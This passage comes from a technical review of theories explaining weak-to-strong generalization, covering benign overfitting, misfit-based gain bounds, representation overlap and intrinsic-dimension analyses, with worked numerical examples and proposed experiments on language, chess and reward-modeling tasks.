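Both of these theories depend on the student not fitting some of the wrong labels. But Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student can fit all of its training labels exactly, including the wrong ones, and still become almost perfectly accurate on new examples. This effect is called *benign overfitting*.

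In their mathematical model, an input is a long list of normally distributed numbers, called features, and the true label is the sign of one of them. The strong model has about $n^p$ features, where $n$ is the number of correct labels available to the supervisor. About $n^r$ of these, including the one that determines the label, are "favored", meaning they vary more than the rest. Together, the favored features account for a share $n^{-q}$ of the total variation, so each one stands out less when $q + r$ is larger. The weak model has a subset of these features, including the one that determines the label, but its favored features stand out less.

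Both models are linear classifiers, and training selects the smallest weights that fit every label. The supervisor trains on its $n$ correct labels and then labels $n^u$ new examples, with $u$ greater than 1. Wu and Sahai focus on the case where the supervisor's accuracy falls toward 50% as $n$ grows. The student's accuracy nevertheless approaches 100% if

$$u > (q_w + r_w) - \min\{1-r,\; p+1-2(q+r)\},$$

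where $q_w$ and $r_w$ are the supervisor's values of $q$ and $r$. If $u$ is below this threshold, the student ends up guessing too. A supervisor with poorer features therefore has to provide more weak labels.

For example, let $p = 2$, $r = 0.3$ and $q = 0.9$ for the student and $q_w + r_w = 1.7$ for the supervisor. The threshold is then $u = 1.1$, and the proof covers values of $u$ up to 1.2. With $n = 10{,}000$, these two values correspond to about 25,000 and 63,000 weak labels. These counts are only orders of magnitude, because the theorem describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit.

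To see why the student succeeds, split its prediction into a part due to the true signal and a part due to everything else. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of the first part to the second, the student's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\lambda).$$

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53%, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. The supervisor's errors are consistent, since it always gives the same answer to the same input. But they depend on many features that the student's representation doesn't emphasize, so they affect the student much like random noise. As the number of weak labels grows, the true signal comes to outweigh this noise. The contrast between supervisors A and B therefore depends on whether the errors form a pattern that the student easily learns, which even perfectly consistent errors might not do.

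Wu and Sahai prove only that the student either succeeds or guesses. They expect, but have not proved, a third phase in which it copies its supervisor. This could happen when the supervisor's errors depend on a feature that is moderately prominent to the student, or when there are far more weak labels than features. Adding weak labels could therefore help at first and hurt later. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a student trained on artificial data went through a similar sequence as the number of weak labels grew from 75 to 20,000.

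The jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy that Wu and Sahai proved is also sharper than what happens in practice. In their simulations with 50 correct labels, accuracy rose gradually as they added weak labels. They expect smaller improvements on real tasks because the correct answer rarely depends on a single prominent feature.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a less optimistic result. In its framework, the weak labels have systematic biases, and naive training on them does not lead to the correct function however much data the student has. This doesn't contradict Wu and Sahai's theorem, which rests on different assumptions about the errors. Which assumptions fit a given task has to be tested empirically.

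### What it would take to rank the tasks

To rank language tasks, chess and reward modeling by expansion, researchers would need a comparable definition of neighbors for all three. They would also need to measure the student's robustness and how correctly and incorrectly labeled examples are connected. Lang and colleagues made these measurements only for film reviews. Paraphrases are natural neighbors for a review, but chess has no obvious equivalent. Moving one pawn can change the best move, so a student that gave similar positions the same answer would often be wrong. In chess, students might therefore correct fewer wrong labels by learning from neighboring positions, but this is conjecture.

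Overlap density is the easiest of these quantities to measure, and the 19 language datasets already provide a partial ranking. But Shin and colleagues varied the density within each dataset and did not test whether datasets with a higher density have larger gains. There is reason to doubt it, because in this theory the improvement comes from hard-only test examples, so it can't exceed the share of those examples multiplied by the supervisor's error rate on them. If the supervisor guesses on all of them, the largest possible gain is about 4 percentage points on Amazon Polarity and 27 on Anthropic HH-RLHF, even though Amazon Polarity has almost twice the overlap density. PGR corrects for some of this, since a task with few hard-only examples also has a smaller gap between supervisor and ceiling.

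The detector counts an example as hard-only when the weak model is unsure, but in preference data the model may be unsure because people disagree about which reply is better. No student could learn a pattern that settles such cases, so the true limit on HH-RLHF is probably well below 27 points. The dataset's overlap density is 40%, slightly below the median of 46% for the 19 datasets. Preferences therefore look like an ordinary language task on this measure, which doesn't support the idea that a lack of overlap caused the poor reward modeling result in 2023. The private ChatGPT comparisons may be different.

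The theory also leaves out easy patterns that point to the wrong answer. For instance, a weak reward model might consistently score the longer reply higher, even when the shorter one is more accurate. Its labels would then be wrong on examples that contain both easy and hard patterns, where Shin and colleagues assume the labels are reliable. Researchers would have to measure whether this is common in preference data.

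Their experiments included no chess datasets. An overlapping chess puzzle might be one in which the best first move is an obvious capture and also begins a long combination. The supervisor would find the move because it is an obvious capture, and the student could learn to see the combination as well. If such puzzles are rare at high ratings, that might help explain why PGR was near zero with the weakest supervisors, but this too is conjecture.

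Wu and Sahai tested their benign overfitting result only on simulated data. To apply it to these tasks, researchers would have to measure how prominent the correct answer is in each model's representation, how prominent the supervisor's errors are in the student's representation, and how many weak labels are available relative to both. They couldn't rank the tasks by the number of labels alone, because more labels could move a student toward success or toward copying its supervisor.

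Their analysis does suggest one experiment on chess. When there are many possible answers, a label that gives only one of them carries little information about the rest. Wu and Sahai argue that in some cases a student would succeed with weak labels that mark several answers as correct, but fail with the same number of correct labels that give one answer each. The chess students in the 2023 experiments were trained only on the supervisor's most likely move. Training them on its probabilities for all legal moves would test whether the labels' format explains some of the difference between chess and the language tasks.

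## Theories that tie the gain to disagreement with the supervisor

Theories based on label errors are hard to apply without correct labels, because nobody can tell which weak labels are wrong. But anyone with a trained student can measure its *misfit*, which is the distance between its predictions and the weak labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proved that under certain conditions the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

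### Why the misfit can guarantee a gain

The theorem is about regression, where the answer is a number, such as the score of an essay. The student keeps its representation fixed and trains only a last layer on the weak labels. For an input $x$, let $g(x)$ be the correct answer, $w(x)$ the weak label and $s(x)$ the trained student's prediction. The distance between two functions is their average squared difference,

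$$d(a,b) = \mathbb{E}\left[(a(x)-b(x))^2\right],$$

so $d(w,g)$ is the supervisor's error, $d(s,g)$ is the student's error and $d(s,w)$ is the misfit. The theorem is

$$d(w,g) - d(s,g) \geq d(s,w).$$

The proof is geometric. Think of each function as a point in space, and let $V$ be the set of all functions that the student could learn. Training on the weak labels picks the point $s$ in $V$ that is closest to $w$. Suppose that $V$ also contains the correct answer $g$, and that $V$ is *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A small step from $s$ toward $g$ then stays inside $V$. Since $s$ is already the closest point to $w$, this step can't bring the student closer to the weak labels. If the step covers a share $t$ of the way, the new squared distance to $w$ is

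$$d(s,w) + 2t\,\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(s-w)] + t^2 d(s,g).$$

For very small $t$ the last term is negligible, so the middle term can't be negative. Expanding the supervisor's error in the same way gives

$$d(w,g) = d(s,g) + d(s,w) + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(s-w)],$$

and dropping the last term, which is zero or more, gives the theorem. In the triangle formed by the three points, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If $V$ contains all linear functions of the representation, the student can step away from $g$ as well as toward it, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

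For example, suppose two essays both deserve a 3, but the supervisor gives them a 5 and a 2. Its average squared error is $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$. Suppose also that the student's representation doesn't distinguish between the essays, so it has to give them the same score. The score that best fits the weak labels is 3.5. The student's misfit is then 2.25 and its error is 0.25, which is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit. The student has copied only the part of the supervisor's error that it can express.

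### What happens when the assumptions fail

The theorem makes no assumption about how accurate the supervisor is or which labels it gets wrong. Its strongest assumption is that the student can express the correct answer. If the two essays deserved a 5 and a 2, the supervisor would be perfect, and the student's misfit of 2.25 would all be error.

Charikar and colleagues produced this case by swapping the weak and strong models in experiments on artificial data. The misfit then matched the amount by which the student was worse than its supervisor. They saw the same reversal when they kept the original models but cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. The larger network learned a worse representation than the smaller one, so training it on the smaller network's labels did harm. Researchers therefore can't tell a gain from a loss by the misfit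 alone. They also need some reason to believe that the student's representation is good enough for the task.

A second theorem allows the student's best possible function to have a small error $\varepsilon$ and lets the student train on $n$ weak labels instead of an unlimited number. The guaranteed gain then shrinks by terms proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and, roughly, $1/n^{1/4}$. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many weak labels.

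### Experiments on numbers, molecules and text

In the artificial experiments, the true representation was a random network with five layers. The supervisor's representation came from a two-layer network and the student's from an eight-layer network, both pretrained on other tasks. Charikar and colleagues trained linear last layers for 100 new tasks and compared the gain with the misfit on each. The two were almost equal, whether the student had the true representation or had only learned an approximation. They remained close when the researchers broke the convexity assumption by adding a nonlinear function, such as a sigmoid, after the last layer.

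For a more realistic test, the researchers predicted properties of molecules, such as solubility. The student used MolBERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on molecules, and the eight supervisors were two-layer models of different widths. Subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error should give an upper limit on the student's error. The researchers also used this limit to choose among the students, picking the one with the lowest limit.

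| Dataset | How far student error exceeded the limit | Error of the student chosen by the rule | Lowest error of any student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.04–0.17 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | 1.14–3.43 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | 0.09–6.53 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The student's average error was above the simple limit in all 24 combinations of dataset and supervisor, so the gain was always smaller than the misfit. In five of them the limit was below zero, and a squared error can't be negative. The extra terms in the second theorem are evidently large here. The rule still chose the best student on two of the three datasets. But always using the widest supervisor would have given the same student on those two and a better one on FreeSolv, with an error of 4.78.

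Charikar and colleagues also tested two language tasks. In one, small versions of the language model BERT supervised a standard version in scoring school essays on six criteria, including grammar and vocabulary. In the other, French language models rated reviews of public services from 0 to 4. The gain and misfit largely followed the same pattern as before. These tasks all have numerical answers, so they don't test the theorem on the yes-or-no questions that most weak-to-strong studies use.

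### Extending the theorem to classification

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to a family of measures called Bregman divergences. Each one is built from a curved function $\psi$ and measures how far the curve lies above its tangent:

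$$D_\psi(a,b) = \psi(a) - \psi(b) - \psi'(b)(a-b).$$

With $\psi(a) = a^2$, this is the squared difference. With $\psi(p) = p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two yes-or-no predictions, which differs from cross-entropy only by a term that doesn't depend on the second prediction. The same geometry works for the whole family and gives

$$\text{CE}(g,s) \leq \text{CE}(g,w) - \text{KL}(s \,\|\, w).$$

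The order of the arguments matters, because KL divergence isn't symmetric. If the supervisor puts 90% on "yes" and the student 50%, the divergence is 0.51 with the student first and 0.37 with the supervisor first. The proof requires the student to minimize reverse KL, which puts the student's prediction first, but ordinary fine-tuning puts the weak label first. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) shows that the proof can't simply be repeated for the ordinary version, because a term that is linear under reverse KL becomes logarithmic.

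Linear probes for classification also fail the convexity requirement. Each probe converts its weighted sum to a probability with a sigmoid curve, and the average of two sigmoid curves is usually not another sigmoid curve. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ probes. This adds an error term that shrinks as $k$ grows, in proportion to $\sqrt{c/k}$, where $c$ is the number of classes.

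With 100 probes, they used GPT-2 to supervise three larger GPT-2 models on four language datasets, including SciQ and BoolQ. As the student grew, the misfit rose and the test loss fell on every dataset, and test accuracy held steady or improved on three of the four. They found the same pattern on images with AlexNet as the supervisor. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Even students trained on correct labels had a substantial loss, so the assumption that the student could express the correct answer was false.

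To check that this explained the shortfall, the researchers measured losses against the best strong model's predictions instead of the correct answers. The gain then matched the misfit much better across the language and image datasets together. This result comes closest to confirming the theory across tasks. A larger misfit went with a larger move toward the strong ceiling, at least for probes trained in this unusual way. The result doesn't show the same for the correct answers, and the researchers left out the preference dataset HH-RLHF because earlier results on it were too noisy.

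Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed both the convexity assumption and the assumption that the student can express the correct answer. In exchange, their guarantee is an average over repeated training runs and includes a penalty:

$$\text{gain} \geq \text{misfit} - \epsilon.$$

Several supervisors, each trained on a different sample of data, could have led to the same student. The penalty $\epsilon$ is zero if the student predicts the average of what those supervisors would predict, because it has then dropped the quirks of its particular supervisor. For squared error, $\epsilon$ is twice the student's typical error multiplied by its typical distance from this average, so calculating it requires correct labels.

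Xu and colleagues used full fine-tuning of GPT-2 and Qwen models in their experiments. Replacing one supervisor's labels with the average prediction of several lowered the student's loss, as the theory suggests. Reversing the cross-entropy loss raised accuracy for all six pairs of models on the preference dataset HH-RLHF, by an average of 0.7 points. On CAI-Harmless, a preference dataset about which reply is less harmful, it lowered accuracy for five of the six pairs. The difference may come from the supervisor's confidence, since accuracies were between 66% and 71% on HH-RLHF but above 92% on CAI-Harmless. Xu and colleagues show that the reversed loss is less sensitive to the supervisor's uncertainty, which matters most when the supervisor is often unsure.

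For ordinary KL training, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a limit that works in both directions:

$$|\,\text{student's loss} - \text{supervisor's loss}\,| \leq C\sqrt{\text{KL}(w \,\|\, s)}.$$

Here $C$ is a positive constant. A student that disagrees only slightly with the weak labels can't gain much, but one that disagrees more could become either better or worse.

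### Corrections minus new errors

Even where the original theorem holds, it guarantees only that the student has a lower squared error than the supervisor, not that it answers more questions correctly. Suppose the correct answer to each of three questions is "yes". The supervisor gives "yes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, so it answers two of them correctly. A student that has to treat the three questions alike gives each a probability of 0.4. Its average squared error is 0.36, compared with the supervisor's 0.44, and the difference of 0.08 equals the misfit, as the theorem requires. But the student answers "no" to all three questions, so its accuracy is zero, compared with 67% for the supervisor.

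Accuracy follows a simpler rule. On a yes-or-no task, whenever the student and supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. Each disagreement is either a correction, where the student is right, or a new error, where the supervisor was right. Therefore

$$\text{absolute gain} = \text{corrections} - \text{new errors}.$$

If $D$ is the share of questions on which the student and supervisor disagree, and $p$ is the share of those disagreements that are corrections, the gain is $D(2p-1)$. It can range from $-D$ (a loss) to $D$, depending on $p$. The examples below are for 100 test questions.

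| Task | Disagreements | Corrections | New errors | Both wrong | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 | +10 |
| Yes or no | 20 | 11 | 9 | 0 | +2 |
| Yes or no | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0 | −4 |
| Chess | 40 | 10 | 5 | 25 | +5 |

In chess, the student and supervisor can also choose different wrong moves, which increases their disagreement but doesn't affect the score. A chess student could therefore disagree with its supervisor twice as often as a student on a yes-or-no task but gain only half as much.

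Noisy test labels have a similar effect on preference data. Suppose that 15 of 20 disagreements are true corrections, but a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random. On average, 12.5 disagreements would then be scored as corrections and 7.5 as new errors, so the measured gain would be 5 points instead of 10, although the models disagree just as often. Such noise leaves PGR unchanged but lowers the gain per disagreement. Comparing the gain per disagreement on preferences and science questions would therefore partly measure label reliability.

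Longer training gives a clear example of bad disagreements. On CAI-Harmless, Yao and colleagues trained students for more passes over the weak labels. The students' predictions moved closer to the supervisor's, and their accuracy fell. GPT-2-XL ended up below its supervisor's 90.95%. Closer copying alone would only have lowered its accuracy to the supervisor's level, so most of its remaining disagreements must have been new errors.

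### Agreement on language tasks, chess and reward modeling

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students agreed less with their supervisors in all three task families, but PGR rose only on language tasks. More disagreement therefore doesn't by itself mean that the student recovers more of the gap.

On the language tasks, agreement fell most on the questions that the supervisor got wrong. These are yes-or-no questions, so a student that disagrees with a wrong answer is right, and it makes sense that larger students gained more. The researchers also found this fall when they measured agreement by cross-entropy, which is closer to the misfit in the theorems. With the confidence loss, some students agreed with the correct answers more often than with the weak labels they had trained on.

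Reward modeling is also a choice between two answers, but its typical gain was at most about 1.2 points, so the corrections and new errors must have nearly canceled out. If a student disagreed with its supervisor on 10 out of 100 comparisons, a 1.2-point gain would correspond to 5.6 corrections and 4.4 new errors. Noisy preference labels could explain some of this near-balance.

The falling PGR on chess is harder to interpret because the ceiling rises with the size of the student. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles. A small student might reach 28% with a ceiling of 40%, and a large one 32% with a ceiling of 80%. The large student gains 12 points and the small one gains 8, but the large student's PGR is 20%, compared with 40% for the small one. The fall in PGR is therefore compatible with a theory that more disagreement brings a larger absolute gain.

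The results with the smallest chess supervisors are harder to reconcile with such a theory. Student accuracy hardly changed with student size, so the absolute gain hardly changed either. If larger students agreed less with these supervisors, as they did on chess in general, the additional disagreements contained about as many new errors as corrections, or were mostly different wrong moves. The published chess results give only overall agreement, which can't distinguish these cases. Counting corrections, new errors and puzzles that both models got wrong would distinguish them, and would require only the models' saved answers.

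### Whether misfit can predict the gain

Misfit can be measured only after the student has been trained. Anyone with correct test labels can then measure the gain directly, so misfit adds little to a benchmark study. It is more useful when correct labels don't exist, because researchers can still compare the student's predictions with weak labels on new examples. But they would have to trust that most of the disagreements are corrections.

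A small number of correct labels could test this. If a student disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of the questions, experts could check a random sample of 100 disagreements. Finding 75 corrections would put the estimated gain at 10 points, with a standard error of about 1.7. This takes far fewer labels than a full test set, but it only works once the student has been trained. To predict the gain on a new task, researchers would need a quantity they could measure before training, such as how similar the two models are.

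A second difficulty is that full fine-tuning violates the convexity assumption in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues. The theorem compares functions of one fixed representation, but full fine-tuning changes the representation, and a single network of the same size generally can't reproduce the average of two fine-tuned networks' predictions. The penalty that Xu and colleagues introduced avoids this assumption, but researchers can't calculate the penalty in advance.

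The misfit in experiments may also have a different source from the misfit in the theorem. In the theorem, a student disagrees with the weak labels because its set of functions doesn't contain them. If a larger student could express everything that a smaller one can, it would fit the weak labels at least as well, so the misfit should fall or stay the same as students grow. In a simplified regression model that Xu and colleagues analyzed, the misfit does fall with student size, toward a fixed value above zero. Burns and colleagues found the opposite with full fine-tuning, where the largest students disagreed with their supervisors most. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models when the training data are limited. If so, the misfit in their experiments depended on what the student could express and also on the amount of data and the length of training,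 which both differed between the three task families.

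## Theories that compare the two models' representations

Researchers can measure misfit only after training the student, but they can compare the two models' representations beforehand. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Yihao Xue, Jiping Li and Baharan Mirzasoleiman, uses this comparison to calculate how far a student will fall short of the strong ceiling. The calculation needs the task's correct answers, but Xue and colleagues also derived a simpler measure that doesn't, and tested it on eight datasets.

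### What each model can express

The theory assumes that both models keep their representations fixed and train only a linear function on top, with squared error and a penalty on large weights. It splits each representation into two parts. The *principal representation* consists of the directions whose variation in the training sample closely matches their variation in the data as a whole. These tend to be the directions along which examples vary most. Examples vary little along each of the other directions, which a model can use to memorize individual training labels with almost no effect on its answers to new questions.

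Suppose the student trains on $n$ examples, and let $y$ be the list of their $n$ correct answers. For each model, let $K$ be the $n \times n$ table of inner products between the examples' principal representations, and define

$$P = \tfrac{1}{n}K\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K + cI\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, and $c$ is the strength of the regularization. Multiplying a list of answers by $P$ gives roughly the part of it that the model can express. Any such list is a mixture of patterns (the eigenvectors of $K/n$), and $P$ multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda + c)$. With $c = 0.1$, it keeps 91% of a pattern with eigenvalue 1, but only 9% of a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01. $P_w$ and $P_s$ are the versions of $P$ for the weak supervisor and the strong student, both computed on the student's training examples.

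### Which errors the student copies

The main theorem gives the student's shortfall, the average squared difference between its predictions and the ceiling's on new examples:

$$\text{shortfall} \approx \frac{1}{n}\left\|P_s(I-P_w)\,y\right\|^2.$$

In the formula, $P_w y$ is roughly what the supervisor outputs, so $(I-P_w)y$ is the part of the answers it gets wrong. Applying $P_s$ keeps only the errors that the student's principal representation can express. The student copies these errors and drops the rest, even if it fitted all the wrong labels during training, which is a case of benign overfitting.

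The student can also learn the supervisor's errors of omission. Suppose a film review's score depends on obvious praise and on irony, which are unrelated, and only the student represents irony. The supervisor's labels don't reflect irony, and because the student represents it, the student can fit those labels by learning to ignore it. If the supervisor's scores also depend on an irrelevant feature that the student doesn't represent prominently, the student doesn't learn that error.

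In this theory, a student gains only if its supervisor relies on something that the student's principal representation lacks. Apart from the effects of regularization, a student that can express everything its supervisor can express gains nothing, even if it represents much more, because it can reproduce the supervisor's output exactly. This is nearly what happened in the SciQ probe experiment by Burns and colleagues.

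### An example with one feature per model

Xue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an example in which the answer $y$ is a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1. The student's main feature is $y$ itself. The supervisor's main feature is

$$\sqrt{\eta}\,y + \sqrt{1-\eta}\,\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is independent noise with the same distribution as $y$, and $\eta$ is the share of the feature's variance that comes from the signal. Both models also have a large number of faint random features.

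The supervisor minimizes its error by multiplying its main feature by $\sqrt{\eta}$, which gives the output $\eta y + \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\zeta$. This output has two faults. It shrinks the answer, which contributes $(1-\eta)^2$ to the squared error, and it adds noise, which contributes $\eta(1-\eta)$. The total is $1-\eta$. The student's main feature can express the shrinkage but not the noise, so the student predicts $\eta y$ and has an error of $(1-\eta)^2$. The ceiling's error is close to zero. Therefore

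$$\text{absolute gain} = (1-\eta) - (1-\eta)^2 = \eta(1-\eta), \qquad \text{PGR} = \frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{1-\eta} = \eta.$$

| Signal share $\eta$ | Supervisor error | Student error | Absolute gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

As the signal share rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the absolute gain falls by almost two thirds while PGR nearly doubles. The gain equals the misfit in every row, as in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues. But the top and bottom rows have the same misfit and very different PGRs, so misfit alone can't determine PGR even in this ideal case.

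PGR also depends on the choice of score. If the models were scored only on whether they correctly say that $y$ is positive or negative, the student would almost always be right at any of these signal shares, because $\eta y$ has the same sign as $y$. The supervisor would be right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time in the three rows. PGR computed from accuracy would be close to 1 in every row, so a PGR that the theory predicts for squared error can't be compared directly with one measured on a yes-or-no benchmark.

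### A measure that doesn't need the answers

To avoid needing $y$, Xue and colleagues consider the worst list of answers there could be. The operator norm of a matrix, $\|\cdot\|_{\text{op}}$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch any list, so

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim C\,\|P_s(I-P_w)\|_{\text{op}}^2,$$

where $C$ is the average squared answer. The norm measures *representation overlap*, or how much of what the supervisor can't express the student can. It lies between 0 and 1, and the theory predicts a smaller shortfall when it is low.

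Calculating the norm requires a cutoff for which directions count as principal and a value for the regularization. The researchers used one pair of settings for all the supervisors in an experiment and another for the student. They then ran three experiments, each with one student and many supervisors:

| Datasets | Supervisors | Student | Part of the student trained | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
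| ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop (properties of molecules) | 150 small transformers | MolBERT | Last layer | The same for all three datasets |
| Two language datasets | 22 text embedding models | NV-Embed-v2 | Last layer | The same for both datasets |
| SciQ, Amazon Polarity and CosmosQA | 28 small language models | Qwen-7B | Whole model | Chosen separately for each dataset |

On all eight datasets, students with lower overlap tended to have lower test error, and the researchers describe the correlation as strong. They measured it with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relationship.

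The molecule experiment is a good test because it used a value of 0.1 for every setting on all three datasets. The supervisors came in three widths and were pretrained for 1 to 50 passes. Some of the narrowest supervisors taught the student better than wider ones, probably because longer pretraining had given them better representations. The overlap reflected this difference in teaching, but model size did not.

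The Qwen-7B experiment is closer to the 2023 study. It used code from that study and fine-tuned the whole student, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Full fine-tuning changes the representation, so the researchers substituted activations from all layers of the pretrained models. Activations from the last layer alone gave worse results.

They also tried 98 combinations of settings on each of the three datasets and reported the best. Finding the best one requires knowing the students' actual errors, so the measure was not really label-free in this experiment. But the correlation was still around 0.6 with the worst combination, so the tuning did not create it. Chance would rarely produce a value that high with 28 supervisors, although seven of them belong to the same LaMini family and are not fully independent. The embedding experiment was more sensitive to the settings, and its correlation was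 clearly positive for most combinations but not all.

Among the smaller supervisors in the Qwen-7B experiment, the overlap still predicted the student's error well, while the size of a supervisor's activations and the number of principal directions predicted it poorly. The overlap therefore reflects more than size.

But all these correlations are with the student's error, not its gain. In the Gaussian example, raising the signal share from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the student's error but also shrinks the gain. Part of the correlation may reflect better supervisors producing better students, and researchers could identify the better supervisors by testing them on a few labeled questions.

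### What a comparison between tasks would require

Each of these correlations comes from comparisons within a single task. They support using representation overlap to choose a supervisor for a given task, but they don't show that it can predict which tasks a given pair of models will do well on.

The theory itself gives a reason for doubt, because the overlap measure leaves out $y$, the term that specifies the task. Suppose researchers label the same film reviews once for praise and once for irony, and the student represents both but the supervisor represents only praise. The two tasks have the same overlap because their inputs are the same, and it is close to 1 because the supervisor can't express irony. But the shortfall is near zero for praise and almost total for irony. Tasks with different inputs, such as chess positions and film reviews, will generally have different overlaps, but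 their labels could still reverse the ranking that overlap predicts.

Putting the answers back gives a quantity that researchers could compare across tasks. When regularization is small and the representations are well behaved, the theory implies that the student's error is roughly the shortfall plus the ceiling's error. Substituting this into the definition of PGR, with squared errors in place of accuracies, gives

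$$\text{PGR} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{shortfall}}{\text{supervisor's error} - \text{ceiling's error}}.$$

A high PGR therefore requires a shortfall that is small relative to the gap. Calculating this ratio would require correct labels for a sample of examples, and a supervisor and a ceiling model to test on them, but not training a student on weak labels.

A fair test would use the same two models on many tasks, with settings fixed in advance using other tasks, and compare the predicted PGR with the measured PGR. The 21 datasets on which EleutherAI found a gap to recover would be a natural starting point. With 21 datasets, the correlation between predicted and measured PGR would have to exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The predictions should also track measured PGR more closely than the supervisor's accuracy does.

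The original contrast would be harder to test. Preference data fit the theory fairly well, since a reward model assigns a number to each reply and a linear function can score the difference between two representations. Chess fits less well because the model generates a move rather than a single number. Researchers could ask whether each candidate move is the best one, but that would make the task much more like the yes-or-no language questions.

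### Errors from a limited supply of labels

*Discrepancies are Virtue*, by Dong and colleagues, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, because it predicts a larger gain when the two models' representations have less in common. The two theories consider different sources of supervisor error. Xue and colleagues focus on answers that the supervisor's representation can't express. Dong and colleagues assume that both representations can express the answers almost perfectly, and that the supervisor makes errors because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels.

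In their model, each representation varies in only a few directions, and their number is its *intrinsic dimension*. Let $d_w$ and $d_s$ be the intrinsic dimensions of the supervisor and the student, and let $d_o$ measure how many directions they share. The supervisor trains on $m$ correct but noisy labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the student trains on $n$ weak labels. When $m$ is much larger than $d_w$, the errors are approximately

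$$\text{supervisor: } \frac{\sigma^2 d_w}{m}, \qquad \text{student: } \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(d_o + \frac{d_s}{n}(d_w-d_o)\right).$$

The student reproduces all the supervisor's noise in the directions the two models share. In the other directions, the supervisor's errors act like random noise, and the student averages most of them out if it has many weak labels.

For example, suppose the supervisor has 20 directions and learns from 1,000 labels, while the student has 10 directions and learns from 9,000 weak labels. Dong and colleagues train the ceiling model on all $m+n = 10{,}000$ examples, so its error is $\sigma^2 d_s/(m+n) = 10\sigma^2/10{,}000 = 0.001\sigma^2$.

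| Shared directions | Supervisor error (in units of $\sigma^2$) | Student error (in units of $\sigma^2$) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 95% |
| 8 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 53% |

This theory comes closer to predicting results for individual tasks, because the number of directions in which the models vary usually depends on the inputs, and researchers can estimate this number without labels. But the prediction holds only if both models can express the correct answers, and researchers can't establish that from the inputs alone. For example, the assumption could hold for a question about praise but fail for one about irony, even when both questions are asked about the same reviews.

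The noise variance appears in all three errors, so it cancels out of PGR. Noisier human labels would increase the absolute gain without changing the share of the gap recovered. If this theory applied to the 2023 reward modeling experiments, random disagreement among the labelers could not alone explain the low PGR, even if it affected both training and testing.

Researchers could test which of the two theories suits a task by training the supervisor on additional correct labels. If its errors shrink rapidly, they came mostly from limited data, as Dong and colleagues assume. If the errors remain, the supervisor probably can't express the correct answers. Dong and colleagues' analysis uses linear regression on fixed features, as does Xue and colleagues' theorem. It applies to full fine-tuning only to the extent that training the whole network acts like training a linear function in a small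 number of directions.

### How pretraining gives the student a starting point

The theories above take the student's representation as given. Yao and colleagues found that weak-to-strong gains emerged during the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, and they also developed a theory of why pretraining matters. In their model, the correct answer to an input $x$ is $f(v_* \cdot x)$, where $f$ is a curved function and $v_*$ is an unknown direction in $d$ dimensions. The inputs vary most along a direction $v$, which represents the main concept in the pretraining data. Pretraining lets the student find $v$, and the alignment $\rho = |v \cdot v_*|$ measures how well this concept matches the task.

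Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, such a direction typically has a correlation of only about 0.016 with the target, or an angle of about 89 degrees. For the functions that Yao and colleagues consider, a number of examples proportional to the dimension $d$ is too few for training to increase such a small correlation, even if every label is correct. The ceiling model, which is trained on correct labels, therefore does worse than the supervisor.

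If pretraining has brought the student close enough to the target, training on weak labels can bring it closer still. Let $r$ be its distance from $v_*$, $\mu$ the strength of the correct signal and $\phi$ a limit on the supervisor's bias. The pull toward the target is at least

$$\mu r^2 - \phi r.$$

This is positive only while $r$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$, so the theory guarantees progress at first but not beyond that point. The student may also lose some of its gain if training continues, because it has the same mathematical form as its supervisor and would fit the weak labels perfectly by copying the supervisor.

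The guaranteed starting region has a radius of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for the three functions the researchers worked out. In simulations, training succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away. The guarantee is therefore a poor guide to how much pretraining a real model needs.

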